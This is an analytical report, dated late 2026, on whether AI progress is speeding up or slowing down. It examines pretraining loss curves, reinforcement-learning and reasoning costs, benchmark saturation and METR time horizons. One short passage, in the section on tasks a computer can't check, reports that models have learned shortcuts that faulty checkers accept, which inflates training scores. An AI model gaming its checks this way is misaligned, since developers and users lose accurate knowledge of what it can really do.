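### OpenAI's loss data

That evidence became public on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, partly so that they could agree on limits to development. The post included figures for 13 of OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining only. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

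Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, the value for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or 0.92. The loss, also called the log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. According to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It began to fall steadily with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still in a model that OpenAI has not released.

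METR fitted two straight lines to the data, and Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The loss now falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Other ways of fitting the trend make the recent fall between four and ten times as fast. The early decline was less steady than the first line suggests. Most of it came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a line fitted only to the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would be almost flat.

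GPT-4.5 is the exception during the flat period. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives it a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. So larger pretraining runs could still lower the loss when many people thought they had stopped working. OpenAI didn't base its other products on such a large model at the time, probably because it was so expensive to run.

This helps explain why people disagree about whether there was a plateau. Raschka thinks the data confirm that pretraining never stopped working. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the method and the second is about the models OpenAI released. The chart can't show whether the scaling law held throughout, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would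 like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI's models stayed on the predicted curve.

### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

The steep fall has several possible explanations, with different implications for 2027.

#### Delayed research

OpenAI may have applied two years of delayed improvements all at once. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could also use the chips it had accumulated. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud and that the largest training runs take three or four months, leaving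 time for at least one more increase in scale.

gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the recent rate will not last, because OpenAI can only catch up once. Suppose the decline slows from 0.156 to 0.05 a year in 2027. It would look like a sharp slowdown, but the loss would still be falling more than twice as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025.

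#### Larger training runs

Larger runs are part of gw's explanation, but they could have produced most of the fall in loss without much help from research. How much compute that would take depends on the floor, which outsiders can only guess. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and that code follows the same exponents as Hoffmann's text. OpenAI would then have needed about 11 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, or about 450 times as much if it is 0.7. A company could plausibly manage an 11-fold increase after holding back for two years. A 450-fold increase would far exceed the growth in its chips, so better data or methods would have to account for most of the improvement.

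Anthropic's experience suggests that efficiency matters a lot. Faisal reports, citing Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. That threshold is about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which is more than three years older. Outsiders had assumed that Anthropic's models took much more.

#### AI-assisted research

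AI systems may have found some of the improvements. Pretraining research involves many small experiments with clear numerical results, which should suit coding agents. The timing also roughly fits, since these agents became much more capable in late 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup inside Anthropic to AI, but it studied a different company and measured performance on tasks, not loss. No published figure shows how much of OpenAI's fall in loss came from AI. If AI did contribute a lot, loss could keep falling this fast or faster.

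#### A measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but says that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

One possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that two equally good models can have very different losses if they divide text differently. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model will average 1.00. The change could therefore have hidden some improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and made the flat period look flatter. It can't explain the fall in 2026, two years later, unless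 OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

The choice of test data may matter more. OpenAI tested its models only on code, so a larger proportion of code in the training data could lower the loss without making a model better at other things. And if AI wrote some of the test code, newer models might predict it easily because it resembles their own output. A small test set makes both problems harder to rule out, although chance alone is unlikely to produce a steady decline in loss across several models.

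#### Evidence from Anthropic

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to its newest internal models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the curve as a response to Pachocki. Each company uses its own test data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

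This makes a pure measurement artefact unlikely, because the two companies measured their models separately. It also supports gw's explanation for OpenAI, which had more ground to make up and improved more sharply. But Anthropic had no comparable stall, so delayed research at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Better methods, AI assistance or larger runs must have contributed to that fall. OpenAI's improvement seems most likely to be a mixture of catching up and faster research, but the published data aren't enough to work out the proportions, which matter for any forecast.

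### Why capability scores did not jump

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in February 2026, though we might expect capability scores to have also risen faster from then if better prediction made models more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the ECI's growth had already nearly doubled from about April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat.

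The two measures are only loosely connected, as a comparison of individual models shows. Faisal reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining did help. But o3 gained 22 points, mostly through reinforcement learning, with almost no change in loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

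On 5 December METR published a possible explanation for the mismatch. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a model's capabilities depend on how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses additional output tokens. The capability indices let reasoning models write these extra tokens before they answer. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly in text prediction in 2026, the combined score could rise steadily even though each component improved in bursts.

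The explanation fits the order of events, but METR calls it a hypothesis and published it in a format that gets less review than its research reports. One test would be to make all the models answer immediately, without reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should then follow the loss more closely, changing little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and rising quickly afterwards. If scores without reasoning also rose steadily, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

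### Pretraining loss as a signpost

The reports of 2024 described a real stall. Sutskever's remark about a plateau matches the flat losses of most models that OpenAI released over the next year. But the stall affected only one input at one leading company, and other methods more than made up for it, so AI capabilities as a whole kept improving. Anyone who took flat loss as strong evidence of a general slowdown would have been wrong for at least two years.

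Flat loss would be more worrying if two or more companies reported it while still increasing their pretraining compute. That would suggest a problem with the method, whereas flat loss with flat compute may only mean that a company is using its chips for other work. The most direct evidence would be a large run whose loss is higher than predicted from smaller runs.

Insiders can see such a miss before the model is released, about seven months before in the case of GPT-4. Outsiders usually have to wait for leaks, such as the reports about Orion, which appeared three months before GPT-4.5. When OpenAI published its figures, some were more than three years old.

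Deliberate decisions could also slow or stop the fall in loss. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and any agreement on a minimum loss would keep developers from going below it.

| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of large runs compared with predictions from small ones | Two or more leading developers miss their predictions clearly and cannot fix the problem in the next run | Three to seven months for insiders, often none for outsiders | A faulty training run, a poor mix of data, inflated expectations | No confirmed miss, but developers rarely publish their predictions |
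| Pretraining loss over time | Hardly any fall for a year at two or more leading developers while their pretraining compute keeps growing | Three to seven months if developers publish promptly | A new tokenizer or test set, the end of a period of catching up, a deliberate pause | Falling by 0.156 a year at OpenAI, about seven times the earlier rate; also falling faster at Anthropic |

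## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Although the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models stayed flat, the models kept improving because the company used compute in two other ways, each with its own limit. It trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it let them reason for longer before answering.

### How a reasoning model learns

The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. A checker marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-reasoning had 90 rounds of this training, making eight attempts at each of 64 problems per round. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that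 these 46,000 attempts used about 460 million tokens and less than 0.01% of the compute used in pretraining.

During reinforcement learning, a model's attempts include a chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. After this training, the model can make good use of much longer chains, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times as long. The training also helped when the length stayed the same, but less.

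GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, so the 22-point gap between them on Anthropic's version of the ECI shows how large the combined gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning was. On the public index, GPT-4o scored 128.8 and o3 scored 147.1. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning gained about six points a year on that index. At that rate, the 18-point gap would have taken about three years to close, but OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

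### The case for a one-time step

Reinforcement learning initially used a very small share of training compute. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on it was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, also cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was below 1%.

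From such a low base, reinforcement learning can grow rapidly while adding little to total compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%, from 1.01 units to 1.10. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 units to 11. A company can therefore go through the early phase only once, unless it finds a new kind of training that also starts small.

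OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, which it had released four months earlier. In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept up a tenfold increase every few months, reinforcement learning compute would catch up with total training compute "perhaps within a year". This phase of rapid growth would then end, and reinforcement learning compute would grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. For example, if reinforcement learning compute started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months while pretraining compute grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in ten months.

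Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might slow after that point. It also warned that developers could run short of suitable problems, and that experiments to find the right ones might cost far more than the final training run. But it thought o3 was very unlikely to be at the ceiling, and said most of the gains so far might have come from better data and methods rather than compute.

### How much compute each gain needs

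Toby Ord's October 2025 analysis was more pessimistic. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart shows compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other shows compute spent on longer reasoning on each question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that both covered a roughly hundredfold range. A hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

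At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten, so going from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase from early versions of o1 to o3.

Ord also compared these methods with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step through longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Matching it through reinforcement learning would take twice as many powers of ten, or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord thought companies had already made an increase of about that size while at most doubling their total training costs. A second such increase would multiply those costs by a million, which isn't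 feasible.

Together with Epoch AI's forecast, this implies a severe slowdown. A 10,000-fold increase in compute for reinforcement learning takes 16 months if compute grows tenfold every four months, but more than six and a half years if it grows fourfold a year.

The estimate for a GPT-sized step is much less certain than the one for AIME. One of the two conversions comes from Andy Jones's 2021 study of a board game, and gains on a mathematics competition may not carry over to other work. More importantly, the calculation assumes that methods stay the same. If researchers learn to get the same improvement from a tenth of the compute, that helps as much as having ten times the compute.

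### After the forecast

In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining, even sooner than Epoch AI expected. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Developers publish so little about how they divide compute between the two that outsiders can't tell when, or whether, the other three companies reached the same point.

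The slowdown in capabilities did not follow. The highest ECI score rose about 12 points in 2025, from 142.7 in December 2024 to 155.1 a year later. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, a rate of about 15 points a year.

More compute for reinforcement learning can hardly explain this by itself. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.4 points, and what was probably another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, by Ord's reading, came with 2.9. If each tenfold increase adds three or four points, fourfold growth a year adds only about two. Even that estimate attributes the entire gain between those models to reinforcement learning, including the effects of other improvements.

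Perhaps the large companies still had plenty of room to scale in late 2025 and were growing their compute much faster than fourfold. Other sources of progress had also opened up. OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again by early 2026, and a better base model gives reinforcement learning a stronger starting point. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The forecast about compute may well have been right, but it was a poor guide to capabilities because it covered only one of several inputs.

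### Does longer reasoning cost too much?

A company pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Suppose it spends one unit on training, split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and one unit on serving customers. By Ord's rule, making reasoning three times longer brings the same gain as doing ten times as much reinforcement learning. The longer reasoning would raise total spending from 2 units to 4, while the extra reinforcement learning would raise it to 6.5. Ord therefore concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most further gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, and that running the models will cost correspondingly more.

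If AI can handle longer tasks only by spending more and more on reasoning, it might eventually cost more than the people it was meant to replace. In a separate analysis, Ord asked whether the costs of AI agents were rising exponentially along with their time horizons. For some models, doing work that would take a person an hour already cost close to what the person would charge, though the data behind this were thin.

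The AI safety organisation Redwood Research disagrees in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A comment on the post proposes checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. An agent that completes an eight-hour task for eight times the price of a one-hour task is no more expensive relative to a person, who also charges for eight hours. Progress can therefore be sustainable even if the cost per task rises, because what matters is that cost relative to a person's wage for the same task.

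METR's time horizons grow about sevenfold a year at a doubling time of 129 days. If the cost of having an agent complete tasks of that length doubled every 90 days, it would grow almost 17-fold a year, and its ratio to a person's wage for the same work would rise 2.3-fold a year. An agent that now costs a tenth of the wage would cost as much as the person in a little under three years. If the cost also doubled every 129 days, the agent would still cost a tenth of the wage.

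Some figures support each side. OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens rose fourfold, from $1.25 for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to $5 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Over the same period, time horizons would have grown only about 2.4-fold if they doubled every 129 days. But newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work. In Ord's own comparison, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match GPT-5's scores on programming and science tests. List prices also include profit margins, which can rise when chips are scarce.

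The cost of a given ability also falls after a model first achieves it. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) documents this for several levels of performance. If a task initially costs three times a person's wage and its price falls tenfold a year, it drops below the wage within six months. High costs at the frontier would then delay the use of new abilities without stopping models from gaining them. The narrower danger to progress itself is that each new gain multiplies costs by more than falling prices can offset, so that companies can't afford to test, train or sell the next model.

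On balance, Redwood's view fits recent progress better, since better training and base models could also explain much of it. Ord could still be right about the next gains. A useful measure would include the full cost of each completed task, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the result. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as each attempt.

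### One speed-up per company

The highest ECI score at any time belongs to whichever company leads, so tracking only that score can hide when each company sped up. In late 2026, nostalgebraist argued on LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so about a year later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so once both had, it was again the faster of the two and caught up.

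The public scores broadly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI gained about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and between 12 and 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, depending on which version of GPT-5.5 we count. OpenAI's scores show no sign of a second doubling. The size of its first speed-up is harder to estimate, because its earlier rate depends heavily on whether we start before or after the large step to GPT-4.

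nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up was simply large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late. One difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. The explanation works only if the company waited until later that year to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and it has not published the figures that would settle this.

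METR instead mostly credits AI-assisted research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Under this reading, both causes could have contributed. METR had already rejected a jump with no change in slope.

The disagreement matters for extrapolation. Suppose a company now gains 22 points a year. If its speed-up was a single lasting step, it will gain 44 points over the next two years. If its pace doubles again in the second year because better AI speeds up AI research, it will gain 66. If the higher rate came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, the rate could fall back to 13 points a year, and the company would gain only 26. Only the last case is a slowdown, although someone who had expected 66 points might describe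 the 44-point case as one too.

OpenAI's record is evidence against the 26-point case because its faster pace has lasted from September 2024 to at least the spring of 2026, longer than a catch-up starting from 1% should take. It is also some evidence against the 66-point case, because OpenAI's researchers have had capable coding agents too, yet its index scores show no second doubling. The simplest reading of the public scores is a constant but faster rate, although they leave out internal Anthropic models that METR saw.

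Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A series of one-time gains can look like a steady trend as long as each gain arrives before the last one runs out, so showing that one gain can't be repeated is only weak evidence of a general slowdown.

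### Tasks that a computer can't check

Reinforcement learning is easiest when answers take little effort to check. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but judging a business plan may take an expert hours, and experts may disagree. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress in mathematics and programming. Models have done worse on tasks that require judgement, but this would signal a slowdown only if the gap kept growing.

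Even for checkable tasks, developers need many good training environments, each combining a task, a simulated workplace and a checker. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and that there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents of bad behaviour. If a checker accepts a shortcut, the model learns the shortcut. Training scores then rise without a matching gain in useful work, so outside tests on new tasks are more informative than a developer's training curves.

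The cost ratio is the better early signal because it can rise for several years before it stops developers from going further. A gap between checkable and other tasks reveals a limit only after the limit has begun to slow progress.

| Signal, most informative first | Reading that would suggest a slowdown | Lead time | What can mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per completed task compared with a person's wage | The ratio for the longest tasks that new models can do at least doubles each year for two years, and later price cuts don't reverse the rise | One to three years, depending on how far below the wage costs start | Scarce chips, higher profit margins, users paying for more reasoning than a task needs | Disputed: Ord found some agents close to human cost; Redwood Research doubts that unsustainable spending drove most progress |
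| Gains confined to checkable tasks | Scores in mathematics and programming keep rising for two generations of models while expert ratings of other work hardly change | Up to a year | Inconsistent human grading, too few tests of judgement | Speed-up clear in mathematics and programming, less certain elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining | Its compute grows no faster than total training compute at two or more leading developers, and each new model brings a smaller gain | Several months | A pause between base models, a switch to more efficient training | xAI caught up in July 2025; no slowdown in the ECI by June 2026 |

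## Benchmark scores and their ceilings

Benchmark scores are the most public evidence of AI progress, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. They are easy to misread because no score can exceed 100%. If models keep getting better at a benchmark, their scores on it will eventually flatten, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

### Why gains shrink near the top

Suppose the share of questions that a model answers correctly follows a logistic curve, with ability in place of time:

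score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. If the best model's ability then rises by one unit every half-year, the top score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3 even though progress is constant. At the bottom of the curve, the same steady progress looks like acceleration, since the top scores over the previous two years would have been 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

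Using the odds of a correct answer instead removes this distortion. In the example, the odds rise from 1 to 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, multiplying by the same factor each time. But this correction works only if a perfect model would score 100%.

Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, so a model gets no credit for answering them correctly. The scores become 45%, 66%, 79%, 86% and 88%. An observer who still assumes a ceiling of 100% and converts these scores back into ability would find steps of 0.85, 0.69, 0.45 and 0.24. Progress would seem to have slowed by almost three quarters, even after the correction.

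OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. A plateau on such a benchmark may reflect faulty tests more than the limits of the models' abilities.

### How benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close together but aren't approaching the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Only stagnation might indicate a limit in the models, although noisy scoring or a poor test can also cause it.

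To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, the saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and close to 0 if the gap is several times the error. A benchmark with an index of at least 0.7 counts as highly saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

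This count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. Large benchmarks have such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated, so the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. With the square root, the index is 0.79, which counts as saturated. With all 1,000 questions, it is below 0.001. When the researchers made this change for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking changed little. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of "nearly half".

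The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 40% would look the same as five models at 98%. So we can't tell from the count of 29 how many of the benchmarks the models had mastered.

Age and size were the features most consistently linked to saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that difference alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions stayed useful for longer because they can measure smaller differences between models. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

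Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks appeared to last longer, but they were also newer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores on a hard benchmark can rise toward the ceiling. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from expert-level questions in many disciplines because models were already scoring well on older tests. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%.

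On the logistic scale this is a rise of 3.5 units in 22 months, or 0.95 units every half-year, which is almost exactly the pace in the example above. If that pace continued, the best score would be about 88% in May 2027 and 95% that November. The yearly gain would fall from an average of 36 points to 21, a drop of more than 40%, even though the underlying ability was improving as fast as before. If one question in ten were faulty, the score would reach only 88% by November 2027, and the yearly gain would appear to have dropped by more than 60%.

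The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's gain, because it could use tools and the models in the first tests could not. The exam also has an official refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Flat scores over the next year would be more informative on HLE-Diamond than on the original exam, as long as the remaining questions are sound.

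### One index from many benchmarks

Since individual benchmarks wear out, Epoch AI combines about 50 of them in the ECI. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function from the first example, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

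A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. On an old benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B 88%. On a new one, B scores 12% and a later model C scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A. C would have scored 98% on the old benchmark, which is too close to the ceiling to measure it accurately, but the new benchmark can measure models at that level.

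The result depends on the slope. If the new benchmark is twice as steep as assumed, its 38-point gap is only one unit of ability, and C is three units above A instead of four. Epoch AI estimates the slopes from models tested on several benchmarks, but most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

The top score on Epoch AI's index is still rising. It was 162.5 in June, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so the choice of benchmarks affects which model appears to be ahead.

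### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale that people can interpret more easily: how long a task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

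probability of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and α determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

The curve averages over tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. But of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved a third every time, a third never, and the rest some of the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and people can do them without prior knowledge of the project.

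#### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if the set includes enough tasks that the model fails. In early 2026 such tasks were starting to run out for the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the results on a handful of tasks strongly affected the estimate.

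The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At a doubling time of 129 days, a horizon would take about 15 months to grow that much, so this one estimate could not have revealed a year-long halt in progress.

The human times were another weak point. In January, METR had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

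When there are few hard tasks, the shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon, and a model can get a lower estimate by doing better on short tasks. Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had actually failed, and its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. Perfect results on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though the results seemed roughly in line with the trend. A reader of the public chart could easily have mistaken the lack of reliable measurements for a plateau in the models' capabilities.

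#### The November update

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes some open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these where the work required judgement.

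The trend has continued on tasks that a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is 21 days shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days. Progress may not have sped up, though, because a change of tasks has already moved the estimate by more than 21 days. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR re-estimated the same models on different tasks. In the new estimates, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by more than half.

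Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, for example by including people's failed attempts at tasks. Including these raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates, so this remains a possible source of error.

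Measuring even longer tasks may also become less meaningful. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a project that would take one person a year. If an AI could handle every part of such a project and plan how the parts fit together, its horizon might jump from weeks to years. The trend would then look faster even if the model had learned little that was new.

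### No natural unit of capability

All these measures convert test results to a scale, and the choice of scale affects whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Lewis argues that none of the scales has a natural unit. For example, nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. The two rises count as equal only because Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve of the same basic shape.

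Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are a real unit but may be the wrong one for capability. In the data Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, AI would have progressed more between those two releases than in its entire earlier history. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. This seems closer to common sense, though a doubling is not a natural unit of capability either.

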